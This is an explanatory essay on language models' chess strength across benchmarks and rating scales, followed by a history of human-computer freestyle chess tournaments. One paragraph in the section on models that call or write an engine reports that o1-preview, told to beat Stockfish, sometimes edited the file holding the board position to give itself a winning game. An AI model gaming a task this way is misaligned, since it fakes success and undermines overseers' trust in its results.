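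The first opponent picks legal moves at random. Anyone who knows how to deliver checkmate should beat it nearly every time. The table shows the average results of the 44 models that won or drew at least one game.

| Result | Models that reason first | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Loss by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Loss for not following instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

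Thirty-five models lost every game because they failed to follow the instructions. Only o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all its games. Many of the other models could play legal moves but made no progress towards checkmate. In one game on the online leaderboard *LLM Chess*, GPT-4o Mini and an opponent that chose its moves at random had each lost about half their pieces when the game reached the move limit.

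These results partly measure whether a model can follow a procedure. About 62 per cent of the mistakes were replies that the program couldn't read as an action, and 38 per cent were illegal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 per cent by itself. When two copies of a smaller model also suggested moves and GPT-4.1 wrote the final reply, the score rose to 78.9 per cent and every game ended normally. The helpers were weak players, so most of the gain probably came from correctly formatted replies.

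The list of legal moves also helps substantially, because it does the job of the part of a chess engine that encodes the rules. Without it, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 63.3 to 36.7 per cent, while o4-mini's fell only from 95.0 to 86.7 per cent.

Kolasani and colleagues then had the better models play Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. The best model they rated was o3 at low reasoning effort, with an estimated rating of 758. The engine's levels imitate Chess.com ratings, and the average Chess.com user is rated 611. The last column below applies the Elo formula to each opponent separately, with the same 35-point correction the researchers made because the models always played Black.

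| Opponent's rating | o3's score | Rating implied by this result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 81.8% | 550 |
| 375 | 72.7% | 580 |
| 500 | 75.8% | 730 |
| 625 | 68.2% | 790 |
| 750 | 71.9% | 950 |
| 1375 | 3.0% | 810 |

If o3 played like a person rated 550, it would score about 24 per cent against an opponent rated 750. Its actual score hardly fell as the opponents got stronger, until it lost heavily to the strongest one. It may have lost about a quarter of its games through its own mistakes regardless of opponent, or the engine's lowest levels may be closer in strength than their ratings suggest. The figure of 758 is therefore a compromise between results that don't fit a single rating very well.

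### Why one model can have several ratings

*ChessArena* rated o3 at 1948, nearly 1,200 points higher than Kolasani and colleagues did. The two projects used different prompts and reasoning effort, but most of the gap comes from their rating scales. A player that chooses legal moves at random got 1524 on the *ChessArena* scale and −122 on the other.

A better comparison uses Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players. It is rated about 1600 on Lichess and 2220 on *ChessArena*, where o3 is rated 272 points lower. If a point represents the same difference in skill on both scales, o3 would be rated about 1330 on Lichess. Magnus Carlsen guessed its rating was around 1200 after watching it play in August 2025.

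The format of the prompt can matter even more. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, against Stockfish at various levels. He estimated its rating at about 1750. Newer chat models played much worse, which puzzled people because those models were generally more capable.

The likely explanation is that the prompt looked like an ordinary game record, with headings and a list of moves that stopped where the model had to play. The model had learned to continue texts like that, and since many of the game records online come from good players, the most likely next move is often a good one. A chat prompt that tells the model to act as a professional and choose between three commands looks nothing like a game record. Four chat versions of GPT-3.5 lost every game to the random player in the *LLM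 CHESS* test because they couldn't follow the procedure.

So a model can have chess knowledge that the usual chat prompt doesn't bring out. Kolasani and colleagues object that the impressive results often came from a few models under ideal conditions, and *ChessArena* cites an analysis that attributes them to memorised patterns. Both cautions are reasonable, but memorised games can't explain sensible play in positions that have never occurred before. The model must have learned something more general about chess, even if it can use that knowledge only when the position is presented in a familiar form.

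Reasoning models are also sensitive to the format. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3 per cent against the random player in the standard test, and 96.7 per cent when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to choose a move. In a separate test, adding the previous moves to the prompt cut its rate of serious blunders from 11.2 to 1.6 per cent.

### Training a small model on chess

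Some of the weakness comes from a lack of practice. *ChessArena* trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model first learned to imitate chess conversations and reasoning from games between language models. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which Stockfish judged its moves.

| Measure | Before training | After imitating examples | After reinforcement learning |
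|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Legal moves without a list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Choice of one of Stockfish's top three moves, with a list | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |

The model began almost 200 points below the random player and ended about 250 above it, ahead of every model in the competition that doesn't reason at length. It still solved only 10.5 per cent of a set of Lichess puzzles, compared with 74.6 per cent for Maia-1100.

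The trained model also improved at coding, mathematics and logic puzzles. These gains could have transferred from chess, but the model had also been trained to imitate reasoning written by other language models, which might have helped with those subjects directly.

DeepMind's searchless chess program plays much better than general-purpose language models but uses the same type of network, so the network type does not explain why language models are weak at chess. DeepMind's program was trained only on chess, while a general model learns the game along with everything else in its training data.

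### The models of 2026

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight language models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement that models played games "not very well atm". According to Chessdom, o3 won, and the models had no tools and received the position only as text.

A knockout between eight players is a poor measure of their relative strength, so Kaggle planned a separate ranking in which every model plays every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* put the number of matches at over a hundred for each pair, but Chessdom's report quotes the organisers as saying more than 40. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a later expansion to poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion.

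Language models' chess ratings rose a great deal within months. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports two rankings from April. Gemini 3 Pro led the ranking in which models had to continue a game record, with a rating of 1810. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, led the ranking in which models could reason, with 1869. The game-record format had apparently lost its earlier advantage, at least for the best models.

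The *LLM Chess* leaderboard, which grew out of the project that rated o3 at 758, shows the change more directly. Doroshenko reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place that spring with a rating of 1511, ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort, rated 1087. If the scale has stayed the same, a player rated 1511 should score nearly 99 per cent against one rated 758.

Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra, run at medium effort, was rated 1864 on a public ranking that approximates Lichess's scale for slow games. The rating is based on only 14 games, and its likely range is about 1660 to 2070. It is close to the 1816 of Maia-1900, an engine that imitates good amateurs, and other models ranked higher. Four models from 2026 on the same list chose legal moves between 98.2 and 99.7 per cent of the time, and models there get a second chance after an illegal move. The leading models therefore play at least as well as decent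 club players and now make illegal moves only occasionally.

Puzzles can be used to compare models with people without relying on ratings. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. To create them, Epoch AI had a weakened Stockfish play games that began with six random moves by each side, then picked positions where it had missed the best move. The puzzles had not appeared anywhere else, so models could not have memorised them.

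When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model reached 40 per cent. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles.

| Player's rating | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000, online | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

A player rated 2035 did much better than one rated 2265, which shows how noisy a sample of 20 puzzles is. The sample was also harder than the full set, and the average model scored about five percentage points lower on it. Even allowing for that, the best models of 2025 were probably no better at these puzzles than a club player. Epoch AI released a corrected version in October 2026 and tested the models again. The new scores were broadly similar but not exactly comparable.

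Developers could also train a model specifically for a chess test. In July 2026 Epoch AI therefore added *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a similar test based on a well-known game that it refuses to name. A model that gets much better at chess but not at the mystery game was probably trained for the chess test.

### Chess strength and overall ability

Kolasani and colleagues compared language models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686, much stronger than the correlation of 0.24 between fluid reasoning and chess skill in people. But the reported p-value of 0.0888 implies that they used only seven results, and several of those came from the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. If the two abilities were unrelated, seven results would still give a correlation at least this strong about 9 per cent of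 the time.

Extra reasoning may explain much of the link. In *CHESSQA*, turning reasoning on raised a model's score by 14.7 percentage points on average, and more reasoning usually helps with programming too. If so, chess would be a rough sign of how well a model reasons through a long problem, which is a modest version of what people hoped for before Deep Blue.

Chess strength seems to track general ability less closely when comparing different companies' models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was better at chess than models that surpassed it at almost everything else. On the Lichess-style ranking, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 1963 points at high effort, about 100 more than GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. The two ratings are too uncertain to show that Gemini is the better player, but Astra had no obvious lead in chess even though it had done far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at learning the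 unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

The converse of the 1958 argument that a strong chess machine must be intelligent also fails, because a system can be very capable in many fields and still lose to a cheap chess program. That result fits both Goldfeder and colleagues' view and Hassabis's, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Models that write or call an engine

Models may not use a chess engine in any of these tests, just as people may not in tournaments. Elsewhere, developers often let language models run programs, and a model with access to the engine Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish does if it copies the moves without mistakes.

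A model could also write its own engine, since the basic method is short and well documented. The *‘AI chess’ directory* lists an engine that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built entirely from 84,688 regular expressions, which are patterns for finding and replacing text. It looks only two half-moves ahead, but it shows that simple operations are enough for a working engine. Beyond the basic method, an engine's strength depends mostly on testing and tuning, and Stockfish has had years of both. To measure what a coding agent can do alone, testers would have to deny it access to existing engines and their code, fix its working time and computing power, and enter the finished engine on a rating list such as CCRL's.

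In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, told language models with access to a computer to win against Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that held the position to give itself a winning one. This resembles Yudkowsky's earlier joke that Kasparov could kick Deep Blue off the table, and a chess engine could not have done it.

Whether an engine's strength counts as the model's own depends on the view of intelligence.

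Yudkowsky counts results however a system gets them, so a model that finds and uses Stockfish has steered the game successfully. But he distinguishes Deep Blue's programmers, who did their work once, from the machine, which had to win each game. A model that writes a chess engine is like the programmers, in that it deserves credit for the design but the engine finds the moves. If the model downloads Stockfish instead, credit for the design goes to the people who wrote it.

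Applying Legg and Hutter's formula requires deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins. If Stockfish is part of the environment, running it counts as an action like any other, and the model gets the full score for chess. If the environment contains only a chessboard, the model can use only what is built into the model itself, including any engine its developers added. The formula can be applied either way, and the model's chess score could differ greatly between the two.

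Chollet would give a model almost no credit for copying Stockfish's moves, because other people supplied the skill. Writing an engine for ordinary chess would be only slightly better evidence of general intelligence, since the model has probably read the code of many such engines. He would be more impressed if a model wrote a strong program for a new game on the day it was invented.

A language model that writes a chess program would also suit Goldfeder and colleagues, who want systems that quickly become good at new tasks and don't mind if they use specialized programs to do so. The chess program might, like Stockfish, be unable to play any other game, but the model could write another program for draughts.

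## Whether human-computer teams beat machines playing alone, 1998 to 2008

People, like language models, can use a chess engine as a tool. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another of the world's best grandmasters. Each player could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had proposed the format, which he called advanced chess. The match ended 3–3.

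Both players had a computer, so the match could not show whether a person makes a computer stronger, which would take games between a team and an engine playing alone. Leading players returned to León for similar events until 2002, according to Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, but the tournament there had stopped allowing computers by 2006 (Crowther, 2006, *The Week in Chess 605*). Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik played two more games with computer assistance in Moscow in November 2007 and drew both. According to Arno Nickel's *Freestyle* (2008), both men thought they had played better than they could have alone, but Anand found it quite difficult, in fast chess, to improve on the computer's moves.

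### The rules of the freestyle tournaments

Eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 came much closer to a real test, because teams and unaided engines could enter the same event. The PAL Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, funded the prizes. The German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* ran the events on Playchess, a server owned by the chess software company ChessBase.

Entrants could use books, friends, grandmasters and as many computers as they liked. For the last event, ChessBase banned only unsporting behaviour. In the first six events, entrants could also leave an engine to play by itself. Nickel reports that one entrant did this for a round in 2006, mainly because he wanted to watch a football match.

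In most of the events, everyone played eight or nine rounds, and the best eight or ten entries went on to a final. The knockout matches of 2005 gave each side 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. The second event cut this to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds. Engines did well, so the organisers went back to the longer limit. Nickel, in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, explains that they wanted people to play "a more constructive role" against the unaided engines. The seventh event allowed 90 minutes plus 30 seconds and barred automatic play, partly because engines kept crashing or losing their connections. With these changes, the organisers favoured teams over unaided engines.

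### The 2005 tournament

The favourites in the 2005 Freestyle tournament were two entries from the PAL Group's Hydra project. Hydra beat Michael Adams the same year, but both entries missed the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that a 16-processor machine playing without any human involvement scored 3.5 out of 8 and came 24th, while a 32-processor machine playing with some human intervention scored 4 and came 16th. The team had installed a new version on the larger machine two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

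An unknown entry called ZackS came first with 6.5 out of 8, a full point ahead of the field. It had also won the qualifying tournament by a full point. Its operator would say only that he was a 24-year-old statistician named Zachary and was not working alone. Many people suspected that a grandmaster was helping, and some thought it was Kasparov.

After the quarter-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Six of the eight quarter-finalists, or 75 per cent, included a titled player. However, titled players could skip the qualifier, and only 11 of the 43 entries in the main event had come through it. The other 32, or 74 per cent, may all have had a titled player, so titled players may have done little better than their share of the entries would predict.

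ChessBase's other evidence was the defeat of Dieb Fritz, the only unaided engine in the quarter-finals. It ran on a four-processor server and could examine five million positions a second, but it lost to Vladimir Kosyrev, a grandmaster rated 2542 who had a weaker computer. In one game, two of Dieb Fritz's pawns got stuck on dark squares, where they blocked its bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until they reached an ending that Dieb Fritz lost because of the bad bishop. ChessBase wondered whether he had foreseen this ending more than 20 moves in advance, which an engine of the time could not have done. But he had offered a draw on move 18, so he can't have been very sure of it.

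Four days after ChessBase published its conclusion, ZackS won the tournament, beating the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final. Dobrov had help from computers and a colleague rated over 2600. ZackS was Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their United States ratings as 1685 and 1398. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 would score about one point in 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500, although American and FIDE ratings don't match exactly. Kasparov confirmed that he had not been involved.

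### How the winners chose their moves

Stephen and Cramton (2005) describe their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. They usually began with three or fewer possible moves, taken from their own experience or from moves that several engines selected. Each then explored different lines. When one found a strong line, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

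They also knew a lot about engines. Stephen said he had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess, and the two believed they understood how each of their programs evaluated different kinds of position. They thought their other strengths were opening preparation, the use of databases and the ability to see past the depth at which an engine stops searching.

The third game of the final shows several of these. The first two games had been draws. In the first, Dobrov was well prepared for their usual answer to his opening, so they switched to another that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16, the opening books had White retreat a bishop, but Stephen and Cramton advanced a pawn, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game, in which players have days for each move. Each move added 15 seconds to a player's clock, and by then they had two minutes more than they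 had started with, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left.

On move 23, almost every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. Stephen and Cramton played a queen move instead, because it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his pawns in the centre. They won the game, and a draw in the fourth game gave them the title.

They admitted that they could not always work out very complicated positions in the time available. In one game of their quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, an international master, they thought they had probably been losing. A single win decided the final, since the other three games were draws.

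### The later tournaments

The next table lists the first seven champions, from Nickel's summary of the series, with the best result by an unaided engine. Nickel was an expert, but he was not independent of the series. He played in the tournaments under the name Ciron and represented the sponsor in freestyle matters.

| Event | Winner | Who or what was behind it | Best unaided engine |
|---|---|---|---|
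| 1, 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs | Dieb Fritz, quarter-finals |
| 2, 2006 | Zor_Champ | Hydra and the sponsor's owner | Rybka, third |
| 3, 2006 | Rajlich | The author of Rybka, with a grandmaster and an international master | None in the final |
| 4, 2006 | Xakru | Two strong correspondence players | Jazzled and Nebula, shared third |
| 5, 2007 | Flying Saucers | One amateur | Unclear |
| 6, 2007 | Rajlich | The author of Rybka and his wife, both international masters | Mission Control, sixth |
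| 7, 2007 | Ibermax | A team of unrated players | Automatic play barred |

Teams won every time, but unaided engines were often close behind. Unaided engines did best in the second event, where an entrant called Vvarkey ran the engine Rybka by itself and scored 7.5 out of 8 in the first stage, 1.5 points more than anyone else, according to ChessBase. ChessBase's *Freestyle tournament* (2006) reports that four of the eight finalists were unaided engines.

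The tournament's sponsor, the owner of the PAL Group, won that final as Zor_Champ, using Hydra on hardware that nobody else could use. It is unclear how much he contributed to the moves. ChessBase's *Fall of the favourites in PAL/CSS Freestyle* mentions rumours, from later the same year, that he combined Hydra with other engines and chose between them. Vasik Rajlich came second using Rybka, which he wrote, and an unaided Rybka run by someone else came third. Those two results are the closest the series came to comparing one engine with and without a person. But Rajlich knew the program better than anyone, and the two entrants' computers may not have been equally fast.

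Engines did much worse at the longer time limit of the third event. About 30 of the more than 100 entries played automatically. If they had been as good as the teams, they would have taken two or three of the eight places in the final, but they took none. Three of them reached the tie-breaks and lost.

One finalist estimated that engines made up 30 to 50 per cent of the field in the fourth event, but only two of the ten finalists were engines. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, interprets the final as a clear but lucky success for skilful teams over engines. However, the two engines, Jazzled and Nebula, came out slightly ahead in their 16 games against the eight teams, scoring 9 points with four wins, ten draws and two losses. Nebula would have tied for first place if it had won its last game instead of losing it.

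The most powerful entry playing without human help was Mission Control, which ran Rybka on 32 processors. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that it won the first stage of the sixth Freestyle event with 6.5 out of 8 and no losses. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten who qualified for the final, so engines alone qualified at about the same rate as teams.

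Mission Control scored only 4 out of 9 in the final and came sixth. But teams did not clearly outperform engines there either. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Dennis Breder, an international master who shared second place, helped his engine in only two games, both of which he drew. The engine scored 4.5 points on its own in the other seven, nearly the same rate as the winner's 6 out of 9. One of the engine's points came when the opponent ran out of time in a position that looked like a draw.

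Unaided engines won the first stage of the second, fourth and sixth events, but each did worse in the final. The finalists were stronger, and they also had time to prepare for particular opponents, which is easy to do against an engine that always opens the same way.

### What the human partners did

Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician, won the fifth event alone, playing under the name Flying Saucers. His FIDE rating was 2163, a little below the usual level for a master. *Freestyle Chess* (Nickel, 2007) includes Nielsen's account of his method. He ran Rybka on two computers at once. The faster one, which Rajlich had lent him, searched for the single best line as deeply as it could. The slower one compared the best two, three or four moves, so he could see at a glance how many alternatives were worth checking.

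Nielsen chose to use only one engine. He argued that a player has to interpret an engine's output, which depends on knowing which lines it neglects and which positions it evaluates wrongly. Once he knew this about one engine, he doubted that adding a second or third would help much.

A game from the first stage shows what he meant. It seemed to be heading for a draw, but Nielsen knew that Rybka evaluated king-and-pawn endings poorly when they were still several moves away. So he searched by hand for a way to reach one and found a surprising rook move that won. None of the engines he later tested evaluated the move correctly in a reasonable time.

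In the first round of the final, he gave up a rook for a bishop on move 26. His opponents at first wondered whether he had slipped with the mouse. He had studied the opening for months and prepared the game as far as move 34. After the sacrifice, his opponents spent 20 minutes on one move and had about 25 minutes left, while he still had a full hour.

Mission Control lost to similar preparation in the first round of its final. Nick Carlin's team, Flyingfatman, led it into a well-known line and then played a fairly new move that was not in its opening book, the file of prepared moves that an engine plays without calculating. Mission Control kept moving quickly in a position that needed a long search. After a short analysis with its engine, the team made a bishop move that prepared a rook sacrifice. The attack depended on a further sacrifice several moves later, which Mission Control's search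 did not reach until it had no defence.

The human partners did much of their work before the game, by finding openings that engines handled badly. During the game, they decided which lines deserved more of the computers' time and when to ignore an engine's first choice. Ernest Davis had credited Kasparov with something similar against Deep Blue in 1996. This ability is more general than any an engine has, although Nielsen could apply it only because he had learned how Rybka behaves.

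People also lost points for their teams. Campolungo, a strong correspondence player, made two mouse slips in the final of the third event, and one of them turned a level position into a lost one. Another slip decided a game in the fifth final. Blauert repeatedly ran short of time, which is far more dangerous against an engine than against a tired person. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, thinks people's good positional ideas decided the third event, not hardware, but he also blames people for many of the mistakes.

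### Regan's comparison of the moves

With so many draws, results alone are a poor guide to who played better. In 2013 Regan applied his method of rating moves instead of results to all eight tournaments. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes how he had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the games, looking 19 half-moves ahead, and calculated three numbers for each performance of at least 100 moves:

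1. How often the player chose the same move as Stockfish.
2. The average error, meaning how much Stockfish thought each move had given away.
3. The same average, with errors counting for less when one side was already well ahead, because players tend to make larger errors in such positions.

He left out positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead.

Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle events with 425 from computer tournaments of the same years and 424 from matches run by CEGT, which publishes an engine rating list. The freestyle and computer groups were almost equal in size, so if they had been equal in quality, each would have taken about half of the top places.

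Freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places for agreement with Stockfish, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They took slightly less than half of the places on both measures of error.

These results are compatible, because a player can agree with Stockfish more often and still have a larger average error. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 80 per cent of moves and makes an error of 0.2 pawns on each of the others. The average error is 0.04 pawns a move. A second player matches it on only 70 per cent of moves but makes an error of 0.1 pawns on each of the rest, for an average of 0.03.

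Regan traces the difference to the CEGT matches, which had much lower errors than the other computer events. Thinking time may be part of the reason. CEGT gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves, whereas a freestyle player with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move had at most 70 minutes for them. More time should help an engine avoid serious mistakes. Teams may have agreed with Stockfish more often because of how they chose moves. If a team prefers moves that two or three engines recommend, another strong engine is likely to recommend them too. Regan did not test either explanation.

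His choice of engine could also have affected the result. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 as the judge, which may have favoured the many teams that had played with older versions of Rybka, because those versions evaluated positions similarly. He therefore repeated the work with Stockfish, which existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung when most of the games were played. This removes the most obvious bias, but the study would still count a person's good move as an error if Stockfish 4 misjudged it.

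The 850 performances appear to include every freestyle entry, and in some events up to half the entries were engines playing automatically. Regan was therefore comparing a mixture of teams and engines with engines alone. If teams were better, the mixture would hide part of their advantage.

### Hardware, openings and luck

Computing power is the first possible explanation for the teams' success to rule out, because they often had a lot of it. Nielsen borrowed a four-core computer for his winning final, and Nickel used an eight-core machine in the same event. One Czech team ran five engines, and one of its members connected to about five computers at once. But more hardware did not guarantee a win. Hydra in 2005 and Mission Control in the 2007 final both failed with 32 processors. Other programs have gained 60 to 80 rating points per doubling of computing power, so 32 processors would be worth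 around 200 points more than four if an engine could use them all efficiently. The other finalists' good preparation apparently made up for whatever part of that advantage Mission Control actually gained.

The human contribution is harder to separate from the use of several engines. Disagreement between two engines is a useful warning, and most unaided entries ran only one. A simple program could have collected the engines' votes without human help, and it might have played better than any single engine. Nielsen's win suggests that a team didn't need several engines, but he was only one player.

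Opening books make the comparison even less clear. Nebula, an unaided engine, used an enormous book that a person had compiled and that often covered about 25 moves. An "unaided" engine was therefore free of human help only during the game. The teams' clearest wins came from better preparation, so the contest was partly between two people who had both prepared in advance.

Luck also affected the results. The finals had only seven or nine rounds, and in those of the third to sixth events, between 60 and 75 per cent of games were drawn. The fourth, fifth and sixth champions all finished half a point ahead of the next entry, a margin that a single mouse slip could produce.

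A fair experiment would match two copies of an engine over many games, on identical computers with the same opening book, and have a person help one of them. Nobody ran such an experiment in the freestyle series. The best teams were probably somewhat stronger than the best unaided engines between 2005 and 2007, at least when people had an hour or more to think. The results don't support a large gap or give any reason to think that an average team was better than a good engine.

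### Kasparov on process

In a 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a general lesson from ZackS's win, arguing that weak players with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to strong players with a machine and a worse process. According to Nickel, Kasparov had earlier treated the amateurs' victory as an exception, in a 2005 column called "Chess 2.0", and was more impressed by the potential of computer chess.

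The later tournaments support the comparison with strong players quite well, since being very good at chess was clearly not enough to succeed in them and the best operators could do without it. Nielsen won with a rating of 2163, and Anson Williams, who led Ibermax, had no rating at all. A ChessBase report quoted in The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess* gives Williams 23 wins and one loss in 51 games over four events. If the other 27 were draws, he scored 72 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 160 rating points over his average opponent. No grandmaster scored 5.5 or more out of 8 in the first stage of the sixth event, and ChessBase (2007) reports that Vladimir Belov, rated 2600, scored only 4.5 in the fifth.

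The evidence that teams beat strong computers is weaker. ZackS finished far ahead of both Hydra machines in 2005, but one of them ran barely tested software with some human intervention. In the 2006 final, two unaided engines outscored the teams they played.

"Process" is also a vague explanation. It could mean comparing several engines, as Stephen and Cramton did, or knowing one very well, as Nielsen did. It could also mean dividing the work between two people or preparing openings for months. Nobody kept the players and computers the same and changed only the way they worked together. Nickel reports that the first seven champions all had strong hardware, a good opening book and expert knowledge of engines, but he does not say how many of the losers had them too.

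If ZackS had won mainly because of a better process, the team should have kept doing well. Its later results were mixed. Its two members shared third place in the fourth final under another name, and the team came seventh in the fifth, but it finished 63rd in the first stage of the second event and 54th in the first stage of the sixth. In July 2007, the tournaments' rating list ranked ZackS 33rd, with a rating of 2616 from 65 games, 124 points behind Rajlich. The two amateurs had become reliably good at a kind of chess in which grandmasters often struggled, but they were no longer exceptional, perhaps because their opponents had learned to work in much the same way.

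## When people stopped adding strength to the team, and whether other work follows chess

The freestyle series on Playchess ended in 2008, when the best teams probably still had a small advantage over unaided engines. In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that a person with a computer played better chess than a computer alone if the person knew what they were doing, but he thought this might soon stop being true.

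In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog that November, Cowen reported that members of a computer chess forum thought it might have happened already. He listed four things a person could add:

1. Choosing which lines the engine should search more deeply.
2. Noticing where two engines disagree and having them look again.
3. Deciding when a move deserves more time or less.
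4. Preparing a trap for an engine whose opening book the person knows.

Forum members mostly agreed that these advantages still existed but took time to use. Some thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still did in correspondence chess, where players have about a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, people had not helped for some time.

Cowen expected the first, third and fourth advantages to shrink as engines improved. The second might last longer, because two very strong engines can still disagree. But a person would have to search deeper to find the disagreement, and would find it harder to tell which engine to trust. Players could once rely on simple rules, such as that Fritz was better in endings. All this was the opinion of experienced players, and nobody had yet measured it.

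### The freestyle tournament of 2014

From February to April 2014, 30 entrants played one another in a tournament on the InfinityChess server with $20,000 in prizes. Each side had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a team or leave an engine to play by itself. Sixteen always played as teams, and two always left the game to an engine. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results of games between teams and unaided engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

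| Unaided engine | Games | Teams won | Draws | Teams lost | Teams' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic, a private engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The teams' overall score corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. But they played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. If they had played each colour equally often, those rates would have given them about 54 per cent overall, or a lead of 31 points. If teams and engines had been equally strong, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

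The engines were not always at their best either. Nine entrants who usually played as teams sometimes left an engine to play alone because they were busy that evening. Two entrants consistently used Cryptic on very powerful computers, and it scored evenly against the teams. Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. Much of what the teams added was therefore still preparation, as in the earlier series.

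One game shows how a person could still have helped. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check on move 34, but several engines rated it as a draw, and he trusted them and exchanged pieces instead. In later tests, Houdini needed 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above a draw, while Stockfish found it in three minutes. When someone entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that made the check work. Günes's opponent, William Fuller, had noticed how strong the check was while waiting for Günes to move.

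People also hurt their teams' results. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists 15 games, out of the tournament's 435, in which an accident or odd decision affected or might have affected the result. In seven, a player entered the wrong move. Others involved engine bugs or players who resigned too early or left the game. After Molina allowed for these games, the top two entries were only 20 to 30 rating points ahead of the third.

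A four-person team called Intagrand, led by Anson Williams, won the tournament. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives the team's score as 20.5 out of 29. Alvin Alcala came second with 19.5. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, he worked alone, using Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish, partly on rented computers.

### A grandmaster with an older engine

In July 2014 the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, an engine from 2008. He describes the match in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (2014). Stockfish was rated about 240 points above Rybka but had no opening book. Naroditsky lost three games and drew one.

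By the Elo formula, Rybka alone would be expected to score 0.8 points in four games against an engine rated 240 points higher. Naroditsky and Rybka together scored 0.5. Four games are too few to show whether Naroditsky helped or harmed Rybka, but they give no sign that a grandmaster's help could make up for six years of progress in engines.

His account suggests he did some of each. In the first game he followed Rybka's advice and lost a pawn, and in the third he rejected its correct advice and got into trouble. In the second he defended a nearly blocked position for more than 50 moves, then grew tired and quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly rated best. In the fourth he chose the opening he knew best, although Rybka rated it poorly. Stockfish then closed the centre, which pleased him because he thought engines handled such positions imperfectly. Stockfish rated its own position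 as better, but because of this weakness it only moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves, until the rules made the game a draw.

The match also left out the most useful comparison, a grandmaster with Stockfish against Stockfish alone. A reader asked whether the grandmaster's team could win, but the earlier freestyle series had not tested this either.

By 2017 the freestyle results were even harder to interpret. About 60 players had signed up for an event called the Ultimate Challenge, and about a third of them were freestyle players. A participant posted the standings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* when most of the rounds were over. After 12 games, an entry called Zor, which had no team label, was half a point ahead of a team. The labels may have been wrong, so this does not show that an engine was ahead. Zor had drawn 75 per cent of its games. In *$20,000 ICUC*, another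 discussion of the event, a participant named the number of draws as one of the two main problems for any serious future freestyle tournament.

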